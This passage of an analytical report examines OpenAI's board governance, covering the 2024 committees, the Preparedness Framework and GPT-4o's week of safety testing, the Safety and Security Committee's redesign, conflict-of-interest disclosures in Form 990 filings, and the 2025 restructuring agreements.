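If the charter instead required the head of products to notify the committee two weeks before the company gives the public any new way to use a model, the head of products would no longer have to guess whether the site will be popular. The head of safety testing would also send the committee a separate short note, so the directors could compare the two accounts. If the head of products never sent the notice, the breach would be clear on the day the site opened.

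The directors would probably be no better than the managers at predicting how many people would use the site. But while there was still time to delay the opening, they could ask whether tests designed for business customers were adequate for teenagers at home.

Under the stricter rule, directors of a large company might receive hundreds of notices about small changes each month, and they would soon stop reading them. Any workable rule therefore needs a threshold, and somebody in the company has to apply it. The threshold in this example would not cover a major change to the model behind an existing website, which could matter more than a new site. A board can narrow the managers' discretion by tying the rule to facts, such as a new model or a new group of users. It can check how managers use their remaining discretion by occasionally asking for a sample of the launches they did not report.

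### A supply contract with the chief executive's company

In the second invented case, the chief executive, who is also a director, owns 4 per cent, through a family investment fund, of a firm that makes cooling equipment for data centres. The AI company is negotiating to buy $200 million of equipment from the firm. The firm is worth $500 million, so the stake is worth $20 million. If the order doubled the firm's value, the chief executive would gain another $20 million.

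Assuming the policy also covers the subsidiary buying the equipment, the stake is clearly a financial interest under the IRS sample, which covers indirect holdings and firms with which the organisation is still negotiating. But it will go undisclosed unless somebody connects the supplier to the fund. The purchasing staff do not know the fund's investments, and the chief executive, who does, may not be following the negotiations. A yearly list of executives' holdings would let the purchasing staff check for the supplier's name, but the sample does not require one.

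Suppose the chief executive does make the connection but considers 4 per cent too little to matter. Under the sample, the other directors decide whether it matters, because the duty to disclose covers possible conflicts as well as actual ones. In practice, if the chief executive says nothing, their own opinion prevails.

The sample has another gap if managers can sign a contract of this size without the board. It requires disclosure to the directors "considering the proposed transaction", and in that case no director is considering it. Alphabet's guidelines handle this better. Its directors must tell the Audit Committee about any direct or indirect transaction between themselves and the company as soon as reasonably practicable, even if it is ordinary business. Somebody would still have to decide whether the chief executive's 4 per cent stake in a supplier makes the contract an indirect transaction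 with the company.

Once the chief executive has disclosed the stake, the procedure works well. The chief executive explains why the company needs the equipment, then leaves the room. The other directors find a conflict, and the chair asks an outside engineer to look for alternatives. The engineer finds a rival supplier that charges 5 per cent less but would deliver six months later. The directors conclude that the delay would cost more than the discount would save, judge the original price fair, and approve the contract. The minutes record all of this. The company may end up with the contract that managers would have signed anyway, but its directors now know about the stake and have compared the price with another offer.

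Much depends on whom the chair appoints. The head of purchasing owns no shares in the supplier and so might count as disinterested, a term the sample does not define. But he or she also works for the chief executive and might hesitate to recommend a rival supplier.

If the chief executive says nothing, the directors depend on someone else to report the conflict, such as a purchasing manager who recognises the fund's name. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff can report violations of the company's conflict-of-interest policy. Under the IRS sample policy, a board with reasonable cause to suspect that someone failed to disclose a conflict must tell them why and hear their explanation. If it then concludes that they did fail to disclose one, it must take disciplinary and corrective action.

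### Why write down what people already do

A company that adopts guidelines may only be describing its existing habits, so sceptics can reasonably doubt that adopting them changes anything. O'Hare's survey of 50 companies gives this doubt some support. Most of the companies' guidelines left it unclear whether the board had to follow them, and nine were expressly non-binding. Only Citigroup and Facebook committed to disclosing any departure from theirs. Alphabet's board describes its guidelines as a flexible framework, "not as a set of binding legal obligations".

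Formal rules are still worth having, partly because they create records. A director who joins three years later can read in the minutes why the board approved a contract and who left the room. Without minutes, the new director depends on the memory and goodwill of the people who were there, much as OpenAI's newer directors depended on others for an account of WilmerHale's oral findings. Records, and the gaps in them, also help outsiders with legal powers, such as the shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors.

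Formal rules also turn habits into duties. If a chief executive sends the board a monthly safety report out of courtesy, a successor can stop without breaking any rule. If the report is compulsory, directors know they should have received one, and the employee who prepares it can cite the rule to a manager who would rather not send it.

A breach of a specific duty is also easier to act on than a general loss of trust. People still disagree about how candid Altman was with OpenAI's old board, but the absence of a required notice would have been harder to dispute. The IRS procedure would also have given Altman a hearing first, though no written rule can make a board willing to use it against a popular chief executive.

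Publishing guidelines can add some pressure to follow them. The committee that proposed the NYSE rule hoped it would encourage "more conscientious adherence" because investors could read the guidelines. As a private company, OpenAI has not been required to publish its guidelines, but this could change. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted paperwork for a possible share listing and had not decided on the timing.

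The listed company would have to post its guidelines within five business days of listing if it chose the NYSE, but would not have to publish any on Nasdaq. The NYSE requires companies to post only the charters of their audit, pay and nomination committees, and of any committee that takes over pay or nomination work. A company whose majority holder controls the election of directors does not need pay or nomination committees. OpenAI could therefore list on either exchange without publishing the charter of a mission or safety committee.

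## The Mission and Strategy committee and the safety committee, 2024

The Mission and Strategy committee was the only new committee the board named in March 2024, and hardly anything has come out about it since. OpenAI has disclosed far more about the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the board created in May. The directors also got some safety information from outside both committees, through regular reports that OpenAI had promised them in December 2023.

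### What is known about the Mission and Strategy committee

The March announcement gave only the Mission and Strategy committee's purpose. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, does not mention the committee in its governance part or explanatory notes. This return, known as Form 990, is filed annually by US nonprofits with the tax authority and includes questions about how their boards work. OpenAI's mentions an Audit Committee, a compensation committee and the SSC. The compensation committee had set Altman's pay "in a prior year", so it probably predates the March announcement.

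That omission is weak evidence, because Form 990 does not ask for a list of committees. The three that appear are there because OpenAI mentioned them in answers about other subjects, such as pay, and the form had no obvious place to mention a strategy committee. OpenAI did confirm on the form that in 2024 it documented the meetings of every committee with authority to act on the board's behalf. There should therefore be minutes if the Mission and Strategy committee had such authority and met that year. The question did not cover committees that could only give advice.

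On its web page about its structure, OpenAI names only the SSC. But the page also leaves out the Audit Committee, which certainly existed.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, has summarised the restructuring agreements, which contain the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. According to the summary, the company's board must have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, while the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. The summary does not list a mission committee. The coalition also found no public confirmation that the three required committees exist, so OpenAI's silence about a mission committee, which nobody required, is weak evidence that it does not exist.

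Web searches for the committee's name return the March announcement but no record of its members, charter, meetings or decisions. The committee may still be mentioned in the trial record of Musk's lawsuit, the full restructuring agreements or the directors' biographies. A share prospectus would normally describe a company's board committees, but Wehner reported that OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially in June 2026.

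The committee may therefore be working in private, or the board may have dissolved it, merged it with another committee or never convened it. A small board might let such a committee lapse for practical reasons. At the end of 2024 OpenAI had eight outside directors, each of whom worked an average of five hours a week, according to the tax return. The whole board would also expect to discuss long-term strategy. Because none of the committee's decisions or members are publicly known, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it told directors anything they would not otherwise have heard.

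### The safety reports promised in December 2023

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, when the board still consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. It described how the company would test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks and what it would tell the board about the results.

The framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. For each, the Preparedness team scored a model as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores with safeguards were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

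A decision then passed through several hands:

1. The Preparedness team sent a monthly report to company leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff who assessed the evidence.
2. The advisory group judged each case, and its chair forwarded it to the leadership with proposed next steps. The board received a copy.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the decision.
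4. The board could review the decision, demand more information, reverse it or order a different course.

In a hypothetical example in the framework, a newly trained model scores "high" for persuasion before safeguards. The advisory group accepts the evidence and agrees on safeguards that should lower the score to medium. The leadership approves the plan, and the directors, who have received all the documents, do not overrule it. Further tests and an outside audit then confirm the lower score before the model goes on sale.

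On paper, this answered part of Toner's complaint about safety information. Directors were to receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask", and the team that ran the tests sent them the monthly report, so they did not depend on Altman's account. They could also ask for independent auditors to check the scores. The March 2024 announcement contained nothing as specific about what managers had to give the board.

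OpenAI's leadership still controlled much of the process. It appointed the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and could make decisions without the group. The leadership, the group's chair or the board could change how often the monthly report appeared. OpenAI could redact documents to keep research secret within the company. Changes to the framework went through the same procedure as other decisions, in which the leadership decided unless the board stepped in. The board had the final say on everything, but it had to notice a problem before it could intervene.

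The framework also covered dangerous capabilities rather than product launches in general. A monthly report of risk scores could have assessed the model behind ChatGPT thoroughly without any mention that the company was about to release it to the public as a free chatbot.

The December promises may explain why safety was missing from the March list. Directors who already expected a monthly report may have felt that conflicts of interest and their own working methods were more urgent.

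### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big opportunity to apply the framework, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted that July. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the safety testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers completed the evaluations in only a week, despite complaints from employees.

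OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o's risks. That figure does not show how much time the company's own testers had for the framework's evaluations.

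A representative of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more detailed defence. He said he had seen in April that time would be short and had raised it with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as it had the final model. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed", and afterwards the team said, "Let's not do it again."

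These accounts do not conflict much. The team could finish every planned test in a week and still have too little time to think about the results, and even the unhappy employees expected the model to pass. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution against releasing a dangerous model, but it also let OpenAI keep its launch date whatever the test results, which is roughly what the critics objected to.

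The Post's article describes the team's discussions with Murati and other leaders, and a warning to the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. It does not mention the directors, so it is unclear from the article whether the board saw the scores before the launch or knew that the tests had taken only a week.

The framework may explain why the directors could easily have been too late to object. A monthly report sent in April would have come before the team had tested the final model, and the next one might have come after the launch, so the board would have needed the test results separately and immediately. The framework entitled the board to such documents but set no minimum time between their arrival and a release. Because the advisory group and the leadership came before the board in the process, any delay in testing would mainly have reduced the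 directors' time to object.

GPT-4o was also the first major model that OpenAI launched after the March measures. Neither the Post's reporting nor the OpenAI statements it quoted mentioned the board having a part in the launch, whether through the new guidelines or the Mission and Strategy committee. The press rarely hears about board meetings, so this does not prove that the directors were uninvolved. The reporting does show that senior people in the company knew in April that testing time would be short, and a rule requiring them to tell the board would have been useful then.

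### A safety committee with Altman on it

OpenAI announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, fifteen days after the GPT-4o launch. In between, Sutskever and Jan Leike, the Superalignment team's co-leaders, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had worked on controlling far more capable future systems. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that Altman's role on the new committee could attract scrutiny given such criticism.

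According to OpenAI (2024), the safety committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes within 90 days. OpenAI linked this task to its next frontier model, which it had recently begun to train. Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June, when he became a director.

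The committee also had five members from OpenAI's staff: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Including Altman, six of the original nine members worked for the company, so the committee looked more like a joint working group than a body to supervise management. One advantage was that the three outside directors, none of whom was a specialist in AI safety, would regularly meet people who were. The head of preparedness, for example, could tell them how his team had tested GPT-4o. OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including two former cybersecurity officials.

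But the staff members were reviewing their own processes alongside Altman, the chief executive they ultimately answered to. An employee who thought Altman had set an unrealistic launch date would have had to say so in front of him or find another occasion. Audit committees of listed companies avoid this problem by holding separate sessions, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention any sessions without Altman.

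According to Toner, Altman had often given the old board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Six months after his dismissal, the new board put him on the committee that would assess those processes. The new board had declared its full confidence in him, so the appointment was consistent with its own view.

### The redesign of September 2024

The 90 days ended in late August, and OpenAI published the committee's recommendations on 16 September. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, the head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, who had joined the board in August. The post did not mention that Altman was leaving the committee, which *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported in its headline.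 The new list of members also omitted Taylor and the staff members.

| | Mission and Strategy committee | SSC, May 2024 | SSC, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry out and advance the core mission | Recommend safety and security decisions to the board | Oversee safety and security in developing and releasing models |
| Chair | Not announced | Taylor | Kolter |
| Other members | Not announced | D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and five staff; Nakasone from June | D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman |
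| Regular information | Not announced | Not announced | Briefings on safety evaluations for major releases, technical assessments, and reports on models after release |
| Power over releases | None announced | Advice only | Can delay a release, along with the full board |

OpenAI now said publicly that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. The committee would also have "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, which gave it a way to check what the leaders said. It would approve a new company-wide framework with clear criteria for launching a model. The other directors would receive periodic briefings.

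The post does not specify how far in advance the briefings would take place or which releases count as major. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in 2023 without a review by the joint board with Microsoft, might not have reached the SSC if managers had described it as a minor update of GPT-4. The rule would probably not have covered the launch of ChatGPT at all, since it was a new product based on an existing model.

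It is also unclear whether the SSC could stop a release alone. The September post says it would exercise this power "along with the full board", on which Altman still had one of nine votes. In a document for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave the authority to the SSC without mentioning the board. The precise rule is probably in the board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish. An outline of the SSC's mandate is public, but the full mandate is as secret as the Mission and Strategy committee's.

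OpenAI gave one example of the SSC's work, a review of the launch criteria and safety evaluation results for o1, a model designed to reason at length before it answers. The post did not give the date of the review or any questions the committee had asked. Kolter later testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays.

heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members sat on OpenAI's board. The German news site contrasted it with the Oversight Board at Meta, whose members have no other position at the company. This is a fair criticism of the word as most people understand it. In corporate governance, however, independence usually means independence from management, and by that standard removing Altman and his staff was a real improvement. Directors also have legal powers that an outside panel lacks. heise also reported that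 the committee would have 90 days to act on a concern, but OpenAI announced no such limit. The figure probably comes from the length of the committee's first review.

Time limited the four members more than heise's objection suggests. If each spent five hours a week on OpenAI, as the tax return estimates, they had about 20 hours a week between them for all their board duties. They could read evaluations and question the people who ran them, but they could not repeat the tests, so their knowledge still depended on the quality of the company's reports. Kolter's expertise probably helped more than any change in the rules, because a specialist is more likely to notice when a report leaves out a relevant test.

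### A gap in the March measures or a later stage

The board created the SSC 81 days after announcing the March measures. It may have done so because the events of May showed that none of the March committees was responsible for safety reporting. Or it may always have planned to build its governance in stages, with safety as the next one.

Some evidence supports the idea that the board created its committees in stages. In March OpenAI referred to "additional Board committees, including" the Mission and Strategy committee, which left room for others, and the enlarged board promised further work on governance procedures. Three directors had just joined, and it would have been reasonable for them to learn how the company worked before designing a safety committee, particularly as they were already supposed to be receiving monthly reports under the Preparedness Framework. The start of training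 for a new frontier model also gave the board a reason to act in May that was unrelated to the resignations.

The details fit a hurried response better. The March announcement did not mention a safety committee or a plan for one. The committee formed in May included the chief executive and had no announced power to delay a release. Less than four months later, the board had changed the committee's chair, most of its members and its powers. A 90-day review could be expected to lead to some changes, and Kolter was not yet available in May. But the board did not need a review to see that a chief executive should not help supervise his own safety processes, and it already had enough outside directors to leave him out.

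The SSC's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days. If a March committee had already been examining those processes, the board would have had little reason to give a new committee this task, or would at least have explained how the two would divide the work. The May announcement did not mention the Mission and Strategy committee. Most likely, the March committees had no clear responsibility for safety reporting. The board may well have planned to improve its governance step by step, but there is no public sign that it had planned to create the SSC before the trouble in May.

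The directors were already supposed to receive safety information that spring under the Preparedness Framework, which predated the March measures. The September redesign kept the same basic arrangement, in which staff test the models, company leaders decide and directors can intervene. It also added a small group of outside directors with a specific duty to examine the results, led by someone with the training to understand them. OpenAI has continued to treat the SSC as important. When Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board in September 2026, Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that the appointment would strengthen the committee's work.

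## What filings and agreements reveal about the conflict policy and guidelines

OpenAI keeps its governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policy private, but it has had to describe parts of them to the authorities. Its nonprofit answers questions about its policies every year on Form 990. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 also deal with governance, and California's agreement covers both documents. The tax returns show that in 2024 OpenAI changed how it handled conflicts of interest, but there is much less evidence about the guidelines.

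### Four years of tax returns

In Part VI of Form 990, which covers governance, organisations report whether they had a written conflict-of-interest policy (line 12a), whether directors, officers and key employees had to disclose each year any interests that could lead to a conflict (line 12b), and whether the organisation regularly monitored and enforced the policy (line 12c). They also report whether they had a written whistleblower policy (line 13) and describe public access to their conflict policy, governing documents and financial statements (line 19). They explain some of their answers in Schedule O, a supplement to the form.

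| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written conflict policy (12a) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly disclosure of interests (12b) | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring and enforcement (12c) | The Secretary reminds directors and officers of the policy every year and answers questions | As in 2021 | As in 2021 | Directors and officers confirm their compliance every year and complete a disclosure form; the Audit Committee oversees the policy |
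| Written whistleblower policy (13) | – | Planned | Yes | Yes |
| Public access to documents (19) | On request | On request | Only as the law requires | Only as the law requires |

A dash marks a yes-or-no answer that OpenAI did not explain in Schedule O.

For 2021, 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its enforcement of the conflict policy in the same single sentence, about the Secretary's yearly reminder. In 2022 and 2023 the Secretary was Chris Clark, who reminded Altman of the rules while spending about ten hours a week on the nonprofit and thirty on its related companies, which Altman ran. Those companies paid $325,000 of Clark's $375,000 salary each year.

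For 2024, by contrast, OpenAI states that the policy requires directors and officers to disclose any potential conflict. Once a year they must also acknowledge their obligations, confirm that they have complied, and complete a "conflicts disclosure form". The Audit Committee, made up solely of independent directors, is responsible for overseeing how OpenAI administers the policy.

This is the best public evidence that one of the March 2024 measures changed something. A person who sees no conflict doesn't have to respond to a reminder, but everyone has to return a form, and a missing one is easy to notice. The form also requires more than the IRS's sample policy, under which people only sign a yearly statement that they will comply.

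Altman signed the return for 2023 on 13 November 2024, eight months after the board announced a stronger policy, and OpenAI still described only the reminder. Because the return covered 2023, this is also consistent with the standard disclosure form being introduced in 2024. But OpenAI answered yes to line 12b for 2023, which means that directors and officers already had to disclose their interests every year. Perhaps they did so informally until the 2024 policy introduced the form. Or perhaps OpenAI counted the reminder as a disclosure requirement, though that would be a loose interpretation.

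OpenAI first mentions the Audit Committee in its return for 2023, where it says the committee reviewed the return before the other directors received it. In the previous year's return, OpenAI described a review by its accountants, the Secretary and the whole board. The committee therefore probably took over this review between November 2023 and November 2024, and it may well be one of the "additional" committees that the board did not name in March 2024. The returns do not list its members.

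In its return for 2022, OpenAI reported that it had no written whistleblower policy and would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". The extended deadline for this return was 15 November 2023, two days before the board dismissed Altman. Unless OpenAI filed late, it was already planning to revise its governance before the crisis, so some of the measures the board announced in March may have come from that plan rather than from WilmerHale's review.

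OpenAI says its board reviewed and approved the full 2022 return. If it did, Toner and McCauley, who later complained about Altman's outside interests, joined their colleagues in approving a document in which a yearly reminder was the only enforcement of the conflict policy.

### The withdrawn promise to share the policy

Until its return for 2022, OpenAI told the tax authority that its documents were available on request. In December 2023, Wired asked for the governing documents, the conflict policy and financial statements. OpenAI provided only a limited financial statement, the magazine reported in January 2024. A spokesperson said that since 2022 the company had followed industry practice and no longer gave out other internal documents.

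That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's return for 2022, which it prepared in 2023 and in which it still promised to provide documents on request. The wording is identical to the previous year's, so someone most likely copied it without checking. In the next return, OpenAI replaced the promise with a statement that no documents were available "except as required by law".

The law requires nonprofits to let the public inspect their annual returns and their original application for tax exemption, but not their current conflict policy. OpenAI was therefore free to refuse Wired's request, although anyone who had relied on its tax filings would have expected it to agree.

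The refusal came before the March 2024 measures, when the board had three members. The enlarged board then strengthened the policy and kept it private. Publishing the policy would show whether executives must list all their investments or only those they consider a conflict. That is the most important question about the new form, and the return for 2024 does not answer it. A company has good reason to keep executives' completed disclosure forms private, since they may include family finances and unannounced investments, but the policy contains only rules, so publishing it would not reveal anyone's holdings.

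### Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund shows why the wording of a disclosure form matters. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Microsoft and other outside partners committed about $175 million to the fund, and OpenAI itself did not invest in it. In February 2024 Axios reported that Altman legally owned the fund. OpenAI replied that he had no financial interest in it.

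Toner had complained that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Altman could in good faith have answered no to a question about financial interests. A question about companies that a director owned or controlled, whether or not the director profited from them, would have revealed the fund.

Control of a fund can matter even when its owner makes no profit from it. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he still legally owned a fund with OpenAI's name on it. If he had not returned, OpenAI would have had to negotiate with him over who ran the fund.

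The directors would not have learned from the tax returns that Altman owned the Startup Fund either. Form 990 includes a list of related organisations, and for 2022 and 2023 OpenAI listed its operating and holding companies but not the fund. The omission may have been correct, because the nonprofit did not own the fund.

OpenAI changed the arrangement in spring 2024. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission dated 29 March showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

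The transfer came three weeks after the board announced its stronger conflict policy and could have been the policy's first result. Press coverage is at least as good an explanation, since Axios had already made the ownership public in February. OpenAI did not credit the policy. The directors knew about the fund by the time of the transfer, so the transfer does not show that the new form would reveal an interest they did not know about.

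### What the tax form leaves out

Form 990 is a self-assessment that an officer signs under penalty of perjury. The penalty discourages outright lies, but many of the questions leave room for interpretation. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI answered yes when asked whether it "regularly and consistently" monitored and enforced its conflict policy, and described its method as a yearly reminder. An organisation with a team of investigators would also have answered yes, so the answer alone does not show how rigorous the enforcement was.

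OpenAI's answers about joint ventures also look contradictory. For 2023 and 2024, it answered yes when asked whether it followed a written policy or procedure for evaluating joint ventures with taxable companies. In Schedule O, it wrote that it had no written joint venture policy with its for-profit subsidiaries, but had taken "extensive steps" to protect its tax-exempt status. OpenAI may have regarded those steps as a written procedure, but a reader who saw only the ticked box would not have known that it lacked a written policy for those subsidiaries.

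Altman, the executive whose interests have caused the most concern, signed the returns for 2023 and 2024 and so certified that the conflict policy was enforced. The Audit Committee's prior review makes this less worrying. Altman also replaced Clark as the contact for the nonprofit's books and records. That may be a formality, but it makes the chief executive the listed contact for a director who wants to inspect the records.

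A bigger limitation is that the form covers only the nonprofit, not the business. On lines 28a to 28c, the organisation must state whether it had business dealings above certain thresholds with its directors, officers, major donors, their relatives or companies in which such people together held more than 35 per cent. OpenAI answered no for both 2023 and 2024. In 2024 the nonprofit spent about $7.8 million, including $7.6 million on grants. Its subsidiaries hold the contracts for computing power, electricity and equipment, so a deal between one of them and a company partly owned by Altman, such as Helion, would not change the answer. A contract between the nonprofit itself and a firm in which Altman alone held 20 per cent would not change it either, because his stake would be below the 35 per cent threshold.

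The new disclosure procedure may have the same gap. OpenAI said it applied to "directors and officers of the Organization", meaning the nonprofit. At the end of 2024 these were Clark and the nine directors, including Altman. The return lists Brockman, a senior executive with a stake in Helion, as a former director and president who spent no hours on the nonprofit and forty a week on its related companies. Under the procedure as OpenAI described it, he did not have to complete the form.

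The company has its own conflict-of-interest policy, which probably covers executives like Brockman. But Form 990 doesn't show whether these executives complete a yearly form, or whether the Audit Committee ever sees it.

The return also indicates that the March 2024 guidelines and conflict policy were probably ordinary board policies, which are easier to change than bylaws. Organisations must report significant changes to their governing documents, such as the certificate of incorporation and bylaws, and the only change OpenAI described for 2024 was the nonprofit's new name, adopted in October 2025. The difference between policies and bylaws is smaller at OpenAI than elsewhere, because the directors are also the nonprofit's only members. As members, they elect the board and approve changes to the governing documents, so no separate group could object.

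### Who has time to check the forms

A disclosure form is useful only if someone compares it with what the company is buying, selling and negotiating. The nonprofit's return for 2024 suggests that it had few people to do this. Its outside directors averaged five hours a week each, up from three in 2023. With eight of them by the end of the year, that came to forty hours a week, about the same as one full-time employee, for everything from safety reviews to executive pay.

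The nonprofit reported one employee for 2024, presumably Clark, the only person listed as receiving pay from it. Clark worked ten hours a week for the nonprofit and earned $12,933. The nonprofit spent about $75,000 on accountants and nothing on lawyers, although WilmerHale finished its review that March. The company presumably paid for the review and any other legal advice the directors received.

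If an executive lists shares in forty companies, someone has to find out whether OpenAI does business or is negotiating with any of them, and whether any of them owns a supplier under a different name. The Audit Committee could not do this itself in a few hours a week. It would have to rely on OpenAI's lawyers, compliance staff and purchasing managers, who have the information but work for the chief executive, or hire outside investigators. The returns do not show whether it has hired any.

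Related companies also paid the outside directors, who received nothing from the nonprofit. In 2024 Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000 each, Summers slightly more, and the other four between about $53,000 and $127,500. The eight earned about $971,000 in total, more than the nonprofit's $691,000 income that year, although the nonprofit had $14 million in cash. None of the outside directors received pay for 2023.

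The nonprofit's directors were supposed to supervise the business on behalf of the public, but they relied on that business for their fees and for the staff who could check what executives told them. Companies usually pay their own directors, and these fees were modest by the standards of large technology companies. OpenAI reported that nobody's pay depended on its revenue or profits. Paid directors may well take the job more seriously, and the longer hours reported for 2024 are consistent with that.

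OpenAI's Audit Committee also had less help from outside auditors in overseeing the nonprofit than such committees usually get. The nonprofit was included in independently audited group accounts for 2023, but OpenAI reported that for 2024 the nonprofit's accounts were not audited, either separately or as part of a group. The subsidiaries may have had their own audits. Even so, auditors look mainly for transactions that affect the accounts, and might not notice a private investment in a company with which OpenAI was still negotiating.

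The restructuring entitled the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to the staff and services it reasonably needs for its mission. OpenAI Group PBC, the company that has run the business since then, must provide them free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September 2026 that the Foundation had hired people for its grants and general operations, but found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

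### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in October 2025, sets out the conditions for the restructuring. Its sixteenth paragraph requires "the OpenAI enterprise" to have "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies". "Enterprise" includes the company as well as the nonprofit, so one of the required policies should cover executives like Brockman, whom the procedure described in the tax return apparently missed.

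The memorandum does not define "robust" or require a yearly list of investments, a deadline for reporting new ones, or a ban on executives negotiating with companies they partly own. OpenAI could presumably satisfy the clause with the policy it already had, or with a weaker one that a court would still call robust.

Even so, the clause changed the status of the March 2024 measures, which the board had adopted voluntarily and could have dropped. Since October 2025, OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general has required it to have guidelines and conflict policies of some kind. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This partly answers Toner and McCauley's argument that someone outside the company must have power over it. But the attorney general can enforce only the existence and general quality of the rules, and depends on OpenAI for most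 of the information about how it applies them.

The same paragraph allows only independent directors on the company's three required committees, including the one for audit and risk. The memorandum does not specify which committee must oversee the conflict policies. In 2024 the nonprofit's Audit Committee was responsible for them, but the new audit and risk committee belongs to the company. The company's committee would be closer to the contracts but more exposed to commercial pressure than the nonprofit's. If both have a role, they need a clear division of work, or each may assume that the other has read a form.

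### Who counts as independent

A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Under the memorandum, an independent director cannot be an employee or a member of management, and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement. The board therefore decides whether its own members are independent, and that decision also determines who can sit on the three committees.

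Boards of listed companies make similar decisions, but stock exchange rules limit their discretion. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, for example, a director who works for a customer or supplier cannot count as independent if the payments between the two companies exceed $1 million or 2 per cent of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. The California Attorney General's memorandum contains no such figure. OpenAI's guidelines may include one, since independence is a standard subject for guidelines, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

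David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company in 2026. Not For Private Gain noted that each runs a business that is an important enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. This might give them an interest in lower prices or early access to new models. The conflict is probably mild, because ordinary customers also benefit from reliable and safe products. A large bank could also spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year with OpenAI before reaching the stock exchange's 2 per cent limit. But if the board considers the two directors independent, it should be able to explain why. The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose which directors count as independent, what standard the board uses, and who sits on the three committees.

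### Changing the guidelines

The company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its "Corporate Governance Guidelines". This is the first of six listed actions that require such approval, which also include changing the company's mission and selling its main assets. The attorney general's office evidently regarded the guidelines as more than procedural. The conflict policies have no equivalent protection unless they form part of the guidelines.

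The clause applies to the company's guidelines. The guidelines announced in March 2024 belonged to the nonprofit's board, and it is unclear whether the company adopted their text. The approval right lasts only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares.

In practice, much the same people would request approval and decide whether to grant it. Ten months after the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. If those directors voted as company directors to loosen a reporting rule, they would have to decide as Foundation directors whether to allow it. They owe the Foundation a duty to put its mission first, and must attend yearly training on their duties to each board. The company's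 chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The overlap makes the approval right a weak check on changes the directors themselves want. The right would be more useful against investor pressure, particularly if OpenAI sells shares to the public, because shareholders who found the guidelines too restrictive could not have them changed without the Foundation's consent. It would also become stronger as more directors served only on the Foundation's board. The agreements required at least one such director besides Kolter within a year of the restructuring.

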